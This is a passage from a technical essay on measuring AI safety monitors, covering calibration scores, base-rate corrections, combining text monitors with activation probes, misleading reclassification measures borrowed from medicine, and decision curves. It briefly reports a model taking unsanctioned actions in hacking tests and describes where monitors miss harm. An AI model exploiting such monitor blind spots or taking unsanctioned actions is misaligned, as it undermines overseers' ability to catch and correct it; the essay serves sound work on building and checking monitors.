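| Zero for every run | 0.00010000 | −0.01% | infinite | none |
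| Base rate for every run | 0.00009999 | 0% | 0.00102 | 0% |
| Baseline, three bands | 0.0000990 | 1.0% | 0.00078 | 23% |
| Probe added, three bands | 0.0000980 | 2.0% | 0.00068 | 34% |

A monitor with a skill of only 1% or 2% can still be good. Even a calibrated monitor can rarely give a particular run a high probability of harm, and the Brier score mostly rewards confident predictions. The score also depends mainly on errors in the highest risk estimates. If the baseline put the risk of its highest band at 29%, ten times too high, its Brier score would rise to 0.00017, which is worse than if it gave every run a risk of zero. Overstating the risk of its lowest band tenfold instead would raise the Brier score by only about 0.1%, but the log score by about a third.

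The log score is therefore more sensitive to errors among low risks, but a single case can dominate it. A monitor that gives a risk of exactly zero to a run labelled harmful gets an infinite score, even if the label is wrong. Setting a minimum stated risk, such as one in a million, limits how much any one run can add to the score.

### Why expected calibration error says little here

Machine learning papers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, developers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and take the gap between the average stated risk and the observed frequency in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin.

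In the running example, every stated risk is below 10%, so all million runs fall into the lowest bin, and ECE is the gap between the average stated risk and the base rate. The baseline gets a perfect 0. Shuffling its stated risks at random among the runs would leave its ECE at 0, because the average would stay the same. Giving every run a risk of zero results in an ECE of 0.0001, which most readers would take for excellent calibration.

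Runs outside the lowest bin also have little effect on ECE. If the monitor gave 20 harmless runs a risk of 95%, ECE would rise by about 0.00002, even though the operator would act on those runs first. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with absolute gaps. A stated risk of 0.01% is a hundred times too low if the observed frequency is 1%, but the gap of 0.0099 is slightly smaller than the gap between 49% and 50%.

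Bins with equal numbers of cases help only a little. Each of ten such bins would hold 100,000 runs, and the highest would mix the 10,059 runs above the looser threshold with about 90,000 others. Narrow bins at the top can hold too few runs, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that nearly empty bins make ECE very noisy. A table of counts in bands around the thresholds in use, like the one above, is more informative than any single number.

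### Correcting a score built on balanced data

Developers often train monitors on similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, since a realistic sample would contain almost no harmful ones. The resulting scores reflect the balanced set's base rate of 50%. If π₀ is the base rate in the training data and π the base rate in use, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

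The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the balanced set and 1 to 9,999 in the operator's traffic, so the correction divides the stated odds by 9,999. A stated risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 9/9,999, a risk of about 0.09%. A stated 99% becomes 0.98%, and a stated risk must reach 99.99% to become 50%. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 9.2 from every score, which changes the intercept but not the slope or the ranking.

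The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases change between training and use. Cases within each class must look the same in both, so that their scores keep the same distribution. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly.

It is a strong assumption that an AI monitor's false positive rate (FPR) will stay the same on new data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of a pool of benign messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a pool from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, that had gone through the same filters. The baseline's alarms are right 0.60% of the time at a 1% FPR, but would be right only 0.17% of the time at 3.6%. An operator who still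 entered 1% into the formula would get 0.60%.

Scores can shift even within one benchmark. Gao set thresholds on AgentDojo that should have kept the false alarm rate to 10%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao estimates that the activation monitor had about a 0.2% chance of producing so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

Some ways of preparing data break the assumption by design. Removing doubtful cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did, leaves harmful and harmless cases that are unusually easy to tell apart, so a score fitted to the cleaned data will probably be too extreme in real traffic, even after the correction. SMOTE, a popular balancing method, creates new positive cases by interpolating between real ones, which also changes what positive cases look like.

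*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested several balancing methods on five public datasets. Discarding cases from the larger class lowered the average AUROC only from 0.850 to 0.839, but it raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186. ECE is more informative here because four of the five datasets had base rates of 24% or more. In the fifth, which had 70 negatives for each positive, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, since a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But because the control sample was also balanced, the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing.

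After SMOTE, logistic recalibration on held-out cases reduced the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, whereas the formula didn't repair the scores. Recalibration may not always work so well. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites an earlier clinical comparison in which standard recalibration didn't fully correct the overestimated risks. If the operator has enough labelled cases from real traffic, fitting α and β to them is still safer than using the formula, because the fit doesn't assume that the scores kept their distribution.

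### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding a signal to a calibrated monitor can worsen its calibration. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in harmful runs than in harmless ones. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a text monitor and a probe, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, both fire on a run. Either signal alone raises the odds of harm from 1/9,999 to 20/9,999, a risk of 0.2%. An operator who treats the two as independent multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 400/9,999, a risk of 3.8%. If the probe fires exactly when the text monitor does, it adds no information and the true risk is still 0.2%, so the stated risk is about 19 times too high.

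A text monitor and a probe will almost inevitably overlap somewhat, because both will often respond to the same things, such as a request that mentions stolen passwords. Gao notes that a model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they can't contain information about the outcome that is absent from that text. The probe may still help, because a real text monitor uses the text imperfectly.

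Testing each signal separately doesn't show how much they overlap. In each row below, both signals fire on 40% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones:

| How the signals are related | Both fire, harmful runs | Both fire, harmless runs | Joint likelihood ratio | Risk when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent within each class | 16% | 0.04% | 400 | 3.8% |
| Partly overlapping | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 0.6% |
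| Always together | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.2% |

If two graded scores are identical on every run, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts all the evidence twice, both for and against harm. The runs stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But the calibration slope falls to 0.5 and α is −4.6, the same values as for the miscalibrated monitor described earlier.

The remedy is to fit the signals jointly:

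logit(risk) = a + b₁ · logit(text score) + b₂ · logit(probe score)

If both scores are calibrated and independent within each class, the weights b₁ and b₂ will each be near 1. If the scores are nearly identical, the weights will sum to about 1. The fit estimates the overlap between the scores from cases in which both are known.

The joint fit must use cases that neither component saw in training. A probe has thousands of inputs and can fit its own training cases almost perfectly, so a joint fit on those cases would give the probe far too much weight. Gao avoids this by dividing the training cases into parts, training the components on all but one part, scoring the part left out, and repeating until every case has a score from components that never saw it. Attempts at the same task stay in the same part. Gao then sets the thresholds on a separate set of cases. Most held-out harmful cases will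 come from tests rather than ordinary use, so the parameter *a* still needs the base-rate correction.

A joint fit also complicates the comparison with the baseline, because fitting new weights recalibrates the text score, which could improve the log score even if the probe were pure noise. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) warns that some popular measures show an improvement from worthless markers when the models are poorly calibrated, and it cites a suggestion to recalibrate the models before judging the marker.

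### When calibration matters

An operator with a fixed review quota can ignore calibration, because reviewers who check the 1,030 highest-scoring runs each month will check the same runs whether the top score is 4% or 99%. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that when two models flag the same share of cases, the better one is the one with more events among its flagged cases. Any monitor catches more if it flags more, so *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes its comparison fair by setting every monitor's threshold to flag as many benign requests as the model itself refused.

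The exception is when groups with separately calibrated scores share a quota. If the scores for hacking tests are ten times too high and those for everyday use are correct, the hacking tests will fill the queue.

Calibration matters when the operator sets the threshold by risk, for example by reviewing every run with a risk above 1%. If the score multiplies two redundant signals together, reviewers would then receive many runs whose true risk is 0.2%. The score only has to put each run on the correct side of 1%, so errors far from the threshold do no harm, as Flores and colleagues point out. But an uncertain base rate widens the range over which the score must be accurate. If the score is built on balanced data, a run with a true risk of 1% would score 91% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.0% at 1 in 10,000 and 99.9% at 1 in 100,000.

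Calibration matters most when the operator adds up risks over a whole fleet of agents, for example to forecast the number of harmful runs next month. Small errors on the safest runs can then add up to a large error in the total. The baseline's lowest band contains 989,941 runs with a risk of 0.004% each, or about 40 expected harmful runs. If the monitor's estimate for these runs were 0.04%, the expected number would rise to about 400, and the forecast would be 460 harmful runs instead of 100. This error would not move any run across a 1% threshold, so the reviewers' queue would stay the same.

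## Measuring what a new predictor adds

A signal can be strongly associated with harm and still add nothing to a monitor that already has the same information. Medical researchers have repeatedly faced this problem. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* (Tripathy and Patel, 2026) reviewed 42 studies, mostly of patients who had undergone a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries. High levels of several blood markers were associated with more heart attacks and deaths. But the review did not assess whether any marker improved on doctors' existing risk scores, and no study randomised patients according to a marker result. Tripathy and Patel distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that a marker is associated with the outcome, that it improves prediction, and that measuring it leaves patients better off.

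Gao makes a similar distinction for activation probes. If a probe ranks unseen cases well, its developers have shown "representation accessibility", meaning that they can read something about the outcome from the model's internals. To claim "restricted predictive value", they must also show a gain over a capable monitor that reads the visible record.

### Association and addition

Two logistic models make the difference concrete. Let t be the text monitor's score on the logit scale and s the probe's score.

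baseline: logit(risk) = a + b·t

extended: logit(risk) = a′ + b′·t + c·s

Developers should fit both models to the same cases, so that both benefit from recalibration. The models are nested, meaning that the baseline is the extended model with c fixed at 0. The probe's added value depends on c, while its association with harm depends on c″ in a separate model without the text score, logit(risk) = a″ + c″·s. If the probe's score is just the text score plus random noise, c″ can be large even though c is 0.

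How much a signal adds depends on its own strength and on how it relates to the baseline. Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, give a formula for the best weighted sum of two scores that follow normal distributions:

AUROC = Φ(√((x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (2 − 2ρ²)))

x is the difference in mean text score between harmful and harmless runs, in standard deviations, and y is the same difference for the probe score. ρ is the correlation between the two scores among runs of the same class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the formula's results for a text monitor with an AUROC of 0.90.

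| Correlation within each class | Combined AUROC, probe with 0.80 alone | Combined AUROC, probe with 0.50 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.998 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.80 adds nothing when the correlation equals y/x, which is 0.66, because the text score then accounts for the whole difference in probe scores between harmful and harmless runs.

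In the last column, a probe improves the monitor even though it can't tell harmful runs from harmless ones by itself. This could happen if the probe detects whether a run is a hacking exercise, and such exercises are equally common among harmful and harmless runs. Exercises raise the text score whatever the agent does in them, and the combined monitor can use the probe to subtract that effect. Real gains will be smaller than these, since the formula assumes that developers know the ideal weights, and a correlation of 0.9 with a useless signal would be unusual. But developers who pick probes by their individual AUROC could keep a redundant one and discard a useful one.

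### A fair comparison

The text monitor and the probe have to score the same runs, against the same labels, at the same moment. If the text monitor stops reading one step before the probe does, the probe gets credit for text that the monitor never received. If the text monitor reads the finished transcript, it uses information from after the moment of prediction. In the AgentDojo test, Gao gives both the record up to the agent's first request after it has read the attacker's planted instructions. The comparator is deliberately strong, combining word and character statistics, details of the tools and test suite, and three forecasts from a language model with twice as many parameters as the monitored model.

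The two monitors also need the same tuning effort. A probe will look good if its developers try dozens of layers and training settings but write the text monitor's prompt in an afternoon. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* (Pang, Pilkington and colleagues, 2018) found signs of this problem in 35 studies that added heart scans to the Framingham risk score, a standard estimate of heart disease risk. Many of the studies had altered the score by adding, dropping or redefining items. In studies with major alterations, the score's median AUROC was 0.64 and the scans added 0.07. In those with minor alterations, the score's median AUROC was 0.70 and the scans added 0.05.

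Across the 76 comparisons in the review, adding a predictor helped less when the baseline was stronger (rank correlation −0.46). Some of this is probably an artefact, because a baseline that does badly by chance makes the gain look larger. Even so, the easiest way to make a new predictor look valuable is to compare it with a weak baseline.

As in the previous section, the joint fit has to use scores from runs that the probe was not trained on, or it will rely too heavily on the probe. The developers then freeze both models and compare them on runs of tasks that they have used nowhere else. This last step matters because a model can perform worse on new data. Tripathy and Patel cite a heart-risk model whose C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, was 0.768 on its development data and 0.633 on other patients.

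The uncertainty that matters is in the difference between the monitors. Suppose a test set contains 100 independent harmful runs, of which the baseline catches 60 and the extended monitor catches 75. If the extended monitor catches 20 that the baseline misses, and misses five that the baseline catches, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Separate 95% intervals for the two monitors, about 50% to 70% and 67% to 83%, overlap and make the gain look doubtful because they ignore the fact that both monitors scored the same runs.

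That calculation fails if several runs come from one task, since those runs tend to succeed or fail together. Gao handles this with a paired bootstrap, which draws whole cases at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then computes both monitors' results on that sample and records the difference. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

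### Placebo signals

Even a careful procedure can show a gain from a signal that carries no useful information. Developers can check for this with placebo signals, such as probes of the same design that they train on shuffled labels and put through every later step. They can train a few hundred of these, each on a different shuffle. If the real probe adds 0.010 to the AUROC and a tenth of the placebos add at least as much, the evidence that the real probe improves predictions is weak.

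*Net risk reclassification p values* describes a similar check on a popular measure of improvement. Its simulations use a population of 10,000 people, 10.2% of whom have the event, and four markers with no predictive ability. Each run uses a new draw of 420 people for training and 420 or 840 for testing, and the paper counts how often the measure shows a statistically significant gain.

A probe trained on shuffled labels isn't a perfect placebo. Its output is an arbitrary mixture of real activations, and such a mixture usually carries some information about the text. If the joint fit uses that information, the placebo will show a small but genuine gain. The difference between the real probe's gain and the placebo's then measures how much training on harm in particular helped.

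To test the procedure, developers can shuffle the real probe's finished scores among runs. This removes every link between the probe and the outcome, so any systematic gain must come from an error, such as a recalibration that only one of the models received. In a stricter version, developers shuffle the scores only among runs with nearly the same text score. The shuffled scores are still associated with harm because they rise and fall with the text score, but they can't add anything to the text score, so a measure of added value should show no gain. This version needs enough harmful runs at each level of the text score, and developers will rarely have enough at the low end.

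### The likelihood-ratio test and the change in AUROC

For nested models, the standard test compares how probable each model makes the observed outcomes. The log-likelihood ℓ is the log score times the number of cases, with the sign reversed. The test statistic is

LR = 2 · (ℓ of the extended model − ℓ of the baseline)

Adding a signal cannot lower the log-likelihood on the cases used for fitting, so LR is never negative there. If the signal is useless and the sample is large, LR will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Cook recommends starting with this test because no other test of nested models is more powerful. A signal that fails it is unlikely to be useful in practice, but with enough data a signal can pass it while changing almost no decisions.

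The cutoff of 3.84 assumes that the extended model has one extra weight. If the developers trained a probe's thousands of weights on the same cases, that cutoff would be far too low. This is another reason to use scores from runs outside the probe's training data. The test also assumes that cases are independent, so ten attempts at one task can't count as ten independent cases. On the final test set, where both models are frozen, developers can compare log scores directly. A useless signal will usually make the score slightly worse there, because its weight was fitted to noise.

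The change in AUROC is the most common measure of how much a signal adds:

ΔAUROC = AUROC of the extended model − AUROC of the baseline

ΔAUROC depends heavily on the baseline. Under the formula above, a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 that is independent of the text score within each class adds 0.071 to a baseline of 0.70, 0.017 to one of 0.90 and 0.0015 to one of 0.99. The signal multiplies the odds of harm for a given run by the same factor in all three cases. A small ΔAUROC over a strong monitor is therefore poor evidence that a signal is useless, especially for rare harms, where only the top of the ranking matters.

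The DeLong test, the usual significance test for ΔAUROC, is also unreliable for nested models. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, explain that the test assumes the estimated difference is normally distributed. When the added marker is useless, the two models rank cases almost identically, and the differences cluster near zero, with a long right tail. In their simulations, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution worked only for markers with a strong effect. Bootstrap percentile intervals were the most reliable in nearly all scenarios.

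### Net reclassification and the cholesterol example

By the mid-2000s, heart researchers had proposed many new markers, but almost none noticeably raised the AUROC. Researchers disagreed about whether they needed better markers or better measures of what a marker adds. One group added C-reactive protein and family history to a risk model for women. The AUROC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, but about 30% of the women moved to a different risk category.

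Pencina, D’Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, objected that a count of moves doesn't show whether the moves were right. If 100 people move up to the category above 20% and 25 of them later have the event, the new model has improved the placement of 25 people and worsened that of 75. They proposed counting people with and without the event separately. In the terms of AI monitoring, their net reclassification improvement is

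NRI = [P(up | harmful) − P(down | harmful)] − [P(up | harmless) − P(down | harmless)]

where "up" means that the extended model puts a run in a higher risk category than the baseline did. The NRI is a sum of two differences in proportions, so it can range from −2 to 2 and is not itself a percentage of anything. A category-free version counts every increase in stated risk as a move up, however tiny.

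Their other measure, the integrated discrimination improvement, uses the size of the changes:

IDI = (average change in stated risk among harmful runs) − (average change among harmless runs)

In the running example, the three-band monitors from the previous section give an IDI of 0.011 and raise Brier skill from 1.0% to 2.0%. When both models are calibrated, the IDI equals the gain in Brier skill, so it also tends to be small.

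Pencina and colleagues tried both measures on HDL cholesterol, which doctors already used to predict heart disease. Their sample was 3,264 people from the Framingham study, 183 of whom developed heart disease over ten years. The baseline model contained sex, age, diabetes, smoking, blood pressure and total cholesterol. Adding HDL raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.774, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Among those who developed heart disease, 29 moved up a risk category and seven moved down, so a net 12% moved up. Among the rest, 173 moved up and 174 moved down. This gave an NRI of 0.121. The IDI was 0.009, and both were significant.

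This is weaker evidence that the AUROC misses useful markers than many readers thought, because the p-value of 0.092 came from the DeLong test. HDL easily passed the likelihood-ratio test. Pencina and colleagues report that the Akaike information criterion, which equals −2ℓ plus 2 for each weight, fell from 2,779 to 2,762, so the test statistic LR was about 19. The reclassification table also shows a clear improvement without any new measure. At the 20% threshold, adding HDL raised the number of people flagged from 24 to 35 among those who fell ill, and from 98 to 103 among those who did not. Eleven more correct warnings for five more false ones is a good trade, although the researchers fitted and assessed both models on the same people, which favours the larger model.

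Pencina and colleagues themselves wanted a better AUROC to remain the first criterion, and they warned that the NRI depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of categories and that the IDI depends on calibration.

### Improvement from useless predictors

Critics soon found that the NRI can be positive when predictions haven't improved. According to *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, the NRI is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even on a large independent test set. Independent data therefore doesn't correct the problem, though researchers expect it to do so when a measure looks too good on the data used for fitting.

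In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe and Janes (2013) fitted models on a training set and tested them on 9,581 other cases. Adding four markers to the baseline worsened the ranking, lowering the AUROC by 0.012. Yet the category-free NRI was +0.129 and the two-category NRI was +0.023, both with p-values below 0.001.

The net reclassification improvement (NRI) and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) can both be positive when predictions get worse. Suppose a calibrated monitor assigns a 10% risk to 500 runs, of which 50 turn out harmful, and a 30% risk to another 500, of which 150 turn out harmful. Changing the two risks to 5% and 35% adds no information, leaves the ranking the same and makes the risks wrong. But the predicted risk rises for 150 of the 200 harmful runs and falls for 50, a net 50% moving up. Among the 800 harmless runs, it falls for 450 and rises for 350, a net 12.5%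 moving down. The category-free NRI is therefore 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the IDI is +0.031. The Brier score correctly gets worse, rising from 0.150 to 0.1525.

Overfitting has the same effect as this replacement, because it makes predicted risks too extreme on new data. In the fit by Pepe and Janes, adding the four markers raised the weight on the baseline score from 2.03 to 2.09. A change that small hardly matters for any decision, but the category-free NRI counts only the direction in which each predicted risk moves.

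Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, showed by simulation that the net reclassification index and the integrated discrimination improvement can rank another model above the one that generated the data, even when the other model uses no additional measurements. Unlike the log and Brier scores, neither measure is a proper score. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in the working paper *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, add that miscalibration can't produce a large gain in ROC measures, the Brier score or net benefit (which weighs correct detections against false alarms).

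Defenders of the NRI reply that the critics used badly calibrated models. Leening and colleagues, as summarised by Enserro and Miller, argue that Hilden and Gerds's example doesn't apply to logistic models fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, because it makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate. Leening and colleagues also insist that researchers check calibration before judging a marker, and recalibrate the models if they test them on a new population.

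This reply is correct for well-calibrated models, but it doesn't justify relying on the NRI. Average risk is guaranteed to match the observed rate only on the data used for fitting. A matching average also doesn't prevent a false gain, since the average stated risk in the invented case was correct, at 20%, both before and after the change. Recalibrating the spread would have removed that false gain, though Hilden and Gerds argue that recalibration may not correct every problem. Operators often run AI monitors on new kinds of traffic, so they can seldom assume good calibration. The log score and the Brier score penalise miscalibration directly, and an operator who reports them has little need for an NRI.

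### What an NRI of +0.14 can cost

With only two categories, flagged and not flagged, the NRI is the change in TPR minus the change in FPR. This version can't be inflated in the way the category-free NRI can, but it can still mislead when harm is rare.

The operator in the running example adds a different probe to the baseline at the looser threshold and keeps the same cutoff. Among harmful runs, 20% move above the threshold and 5% move below it. Among harmless runs, 1.5% move above it and 0.5% move below. The NRI is (0.20 − 0.05) − (0.015 − 0.005), or +0.14, slightly higher than the HDL result of 0.121 that made the measure famous.

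| | Baseline | With this probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| False alarms a month | 9,999 | 19,998 | +9,999 |
| PPV | 0.60% | 0.37% | −0.23 points |

Adding this probe produces about 667 more false alarms for each additional harmful run caught, compared with 167 per harmful run caught by the baseline. The original probe in the running example also caught 15 more harmful runs at this threshold, but with no additional false alarms, and its NRI would be +0.15. The two probes have almost the same NRI, although this one doubles the reviewers' workload.

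The NRI averages over each class separately, so one harmful run counts for 1/100 and one harmless run for 1/999,900. This gives one catch the same weight as 9,999 false alarms. That ratio is (1 − π)/π, the odds against harm, and it comes from the base rate rather than from a judgement about how many false alarms a catch is worth. Some operators may accept 667 false alarms for a catch, but they should decide that openly. They should also check how many more harmful runs the baseline would catch without the probe if they lowered its threshold until it raised 19,998 false alarms.

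Cook advises researchers always to report the two halves of the NRI separately. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why. Adding family history to a German diabetes risk score gave an NRI of 0.0998 in 21,846 people, of whom 727 developed diabetes. This was the sum of 0.0619 among those who developed diabetes (a net 45 people correctly reclassified) and 0.0379 among those who didn't (a net 800). The 95% interval was about 0.08 wide for those who developed diabetes and 0.012 wide for those who didn't, because far fewer people developed it.

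The imbalance is more extreme for the operator. By the same formula, the harmful half of the NRI is 0.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24, so the probe could help catch anywhere from 6 to 24 more of every 100 harmful cases. Both ends of the interval for the harmless half round to −0.010. The operator can therefore estimate the increase in false alarms far more precisely than the increase in catches.

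### The information ceiling

A blood test can measure something that isn't in the patient's notes. Activations are different, because a language model computes them from its input. Gao states the consequence as a theorem. Let O be everything that a rival monitor may read at the moment of scoring, let A be the activations, and let Y be the outcome. If A = f(O) for some fixed function f, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

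The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information that A adds about Y when O is already known. For a given O, the activations can take only one value, so they cannot vary with Y. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule for the visible input, h(f(O)), so the best possible rule that uses the input is at least as good as the best one that uses the activations.

The theorem puts no limit on the monitor's data or computing power, but in practice both are limited. The prime factors of 1,022,117 (1,009 and 1,013) are a fixed function of that number, so they contain no information beyond it. Being given them still saves the work of computing them. Similarly, a text classifier trained from scratch on 100 harmful runs has to learn from those runs how an agent writes when it is inventing a false identity. The monitored model has already learned to represent many such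 things from its own very large training data, and a probe only has to find those representations. A monitor that is itself a large language model has had similar training, so a probe should usually add less to it.

Real monitors also fail to make full use of the information they are given, and can do worse with more of it. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged far more of the Mythos 5 actions without the model's reasoning than with it. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more text, since it could ignore the excess.

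A gain over a text monitor therefore means that this monitor, with its particular data and computing power, missed something in the text that the probe picked up. Gao notes that this is not evidence that the activations hold privileged information or reveal a hidden intention. The gain also does not show that the probe is more efficient, which would require comparing the two with equal computing resources or at several training set sizes. The gain can shrink or vanish when the operator installs a better text monitor, so the operator should measure it again after every such change.

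The ceiling no longer applies if the comparator can't read the whole input. Operators may withhold a confidential system prompt from the monitor, cut the early part of a long run to save money, or use a monitor that can't process images. If H is the hidden part, the activations are a function of both O and H, so they can carry information about the outcome that O lacks. The probe might then add a great deal only because the early part of the run contained the warning signs. Developers can check this by giving the missing material to the text monitor in a test. If the gain disappears, sending the full record to the monitor may be simpler than using a probe. If the operator can't share the material in ordinary use, the probe's gain is still useful, but Gao requires the claim to state what the comparator could not read.

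A less obvious omission from the baseline is the model's identity. In AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, but only about a third of all runs. Different models turn the same text into different activations, so a probe score on pooled runs could predict harm merely because it reflects which model produced each run. Developers can easily rule this out by including the model's name in the baseline.

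## From a score to a decision

An added signal can improve a monitor's predictions without improving the operator's decisions. A 0.5% risk of harm justifies reviewing a run if missing the harm would be disastrous and reviews take little effort, but not if the harm is minor and reviewers are scarce. The operator therefore has to state how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm.

### The risk at which an alarm pays

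Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, start from four utilities. For a monitor, let a be the value of flagging a harmful run, b of flagging a harmless one, c of missing a harmful one and d of leaving a harmless one alone. If a run has risk p, flagging it has an expected utility of pa + (1 − p)b, and leaving it alone has pc + (1 − p)d. The two are equal when

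p/(1 − p) = (d − b)/(a − c)

At the threshold p, p/(1 − p) equals the loss from a false alarm divided by the gain from a catch. Only this ratio matters, so the operator can specify it by saying how many false alarms one catch is worth. If a catch is worth 200 false alarms, p/(1 − p) is 1/200 and the threshold p is 1/201, or 0.50%. If it is worth 50, p is 1.96%.

Catching a harm is worth less than preventing it, because an alarm doesn't always lead to prevention. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, if reviewers stop only half of the harms that a monitor flags,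 a catch is worth half as much as if they stopped them all, and the threshold roughly doubles. Experiments that act on alarms, which a later section covers, can measure how often alarms prevent harm.

### Net benefit

The exchange rate makes it possible to put catches and false alarms into one sum. If TP is the number of harmful runs flagged, FP the number of harmless runs flagged and N the number of all runs,

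net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · p/(1 − p)

The unit is catches per run, after paying for the false alarms. For the running example, it is easier to multiply by a million and count net catches a month:

| Monitor | FPR | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Net catches, one worth 200 reviews | Net catches, one worth 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 60 | 9,999 | 10 | −140 |
| Probe added | 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 25 | −125 |
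| Baseline | 0.1% | 30 | about 1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| Probe added | 0.1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 40 | 25 |

If the operator accepts 200 reviews per catch, the 9,999 false alarms cancel out the value of about 50 catches, so the baseline's 60 catches have a net value of about 10. If the operator accepts only 50 reviews per catch, the same false alarms cancel out about 200 catches, and the operator would do better with no monitor than with either monitor at a 1% FPR.

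The probe adds 15 net catches at both exchange rates, because it adds no false alarms. The other probe from the previous section, with an NRI of +0.14, would lower the baseline's net benefit by 35 catches at an exchange rate of 200 reviews per catch, because it doubles the false alarms.

A cutoff can have a positive net benefit and still be worse than another cutoff. Moving the baseline from the tighter cutoff to the looser one brings 30 more catches and 8,999 more false alarms, or about 300 false alarms for each extra catch. An operator willing to review up to 200 false alarms per catch would therefore do better with the tighter cutoff, although the looser one is still better than having no monitor.

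### Reading a decision curve

Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It plots net benefit against the threshold p, which determines both which cases are flagged and how much weight false alarms get. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, describes the procedure. For each p, the analyst flags every case with a stated risk of at least p, counts the true and false positives and calculates the net benefit. The analyst repeats this for other values of p and for each competing model.

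The sums in the table above work differently. Those cutoffs came from a review budget, and the exchange rate came in afterwards, so the results are expected utilities at a stated exchange rate. They match the decision curve of the score only where the cutoff equals p. (An analyst can also treat a fixed alarm rule as a yes-or-no test, with stated risks of 1 and 0. The sums are then points on that test's own curve.)

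The calibrated three-band baseline from the section on calibration assigns its bands risks of 2.9%, 0.33% and 0.0040%. Only the top band exceeds a p of 0.50%, so flagging at that p is the same as using the 0.1% FPR cutoff. The baseline's decision curve at that p is therefore at 25 net catches, not the 10 from the looser cutoff.

Two other policies belong on every decision curve. "Flag nothing" has a net benefit of zero everywhere. "Flag everything" has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) · p/(1 − p), which is positive only when p is below the base rate π. In net catches a month, the curves are:

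| One catch is worth | Threshold p | Flag everything | Baseline | Probe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviews | 3.8% | −39,896 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 reviews | 2.0% | −19,898 | 10 | 25 |
| 200 reviews | 0.50% | −4,900 | 25 | 40 |
| 1,000 reviews | 0.10% | −900 | 50 | 65 |
| 10,000 reviews | 0.010% | 0 | 59 | 74 |
| 30,000 reviews | 0.0033% | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| 50,000 reviews | 0.0020% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

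In the top row, even the baseline's riskiest band is below the threshold, so the baseline flags nothing. In the bottom row, every band is above the threshold, so both monitors flag everything. A monitor is useful only between those extremes, and adding the probe widens the useful range from about 33–24,700 to about 22–39,600 reviews per catch.

Hoessly explains both ends of this range. A monitor beats "flag nothing" exactly when its PPV exceeds p, and beats "flag everything" exactly when the rate of harm among unflagged cases is below p. At a 1% FPR, the two monitors' PPVs were 0.60% and 0.74%, so both beat "flag nothing" at a p of 0.50% but not at 1.96%.

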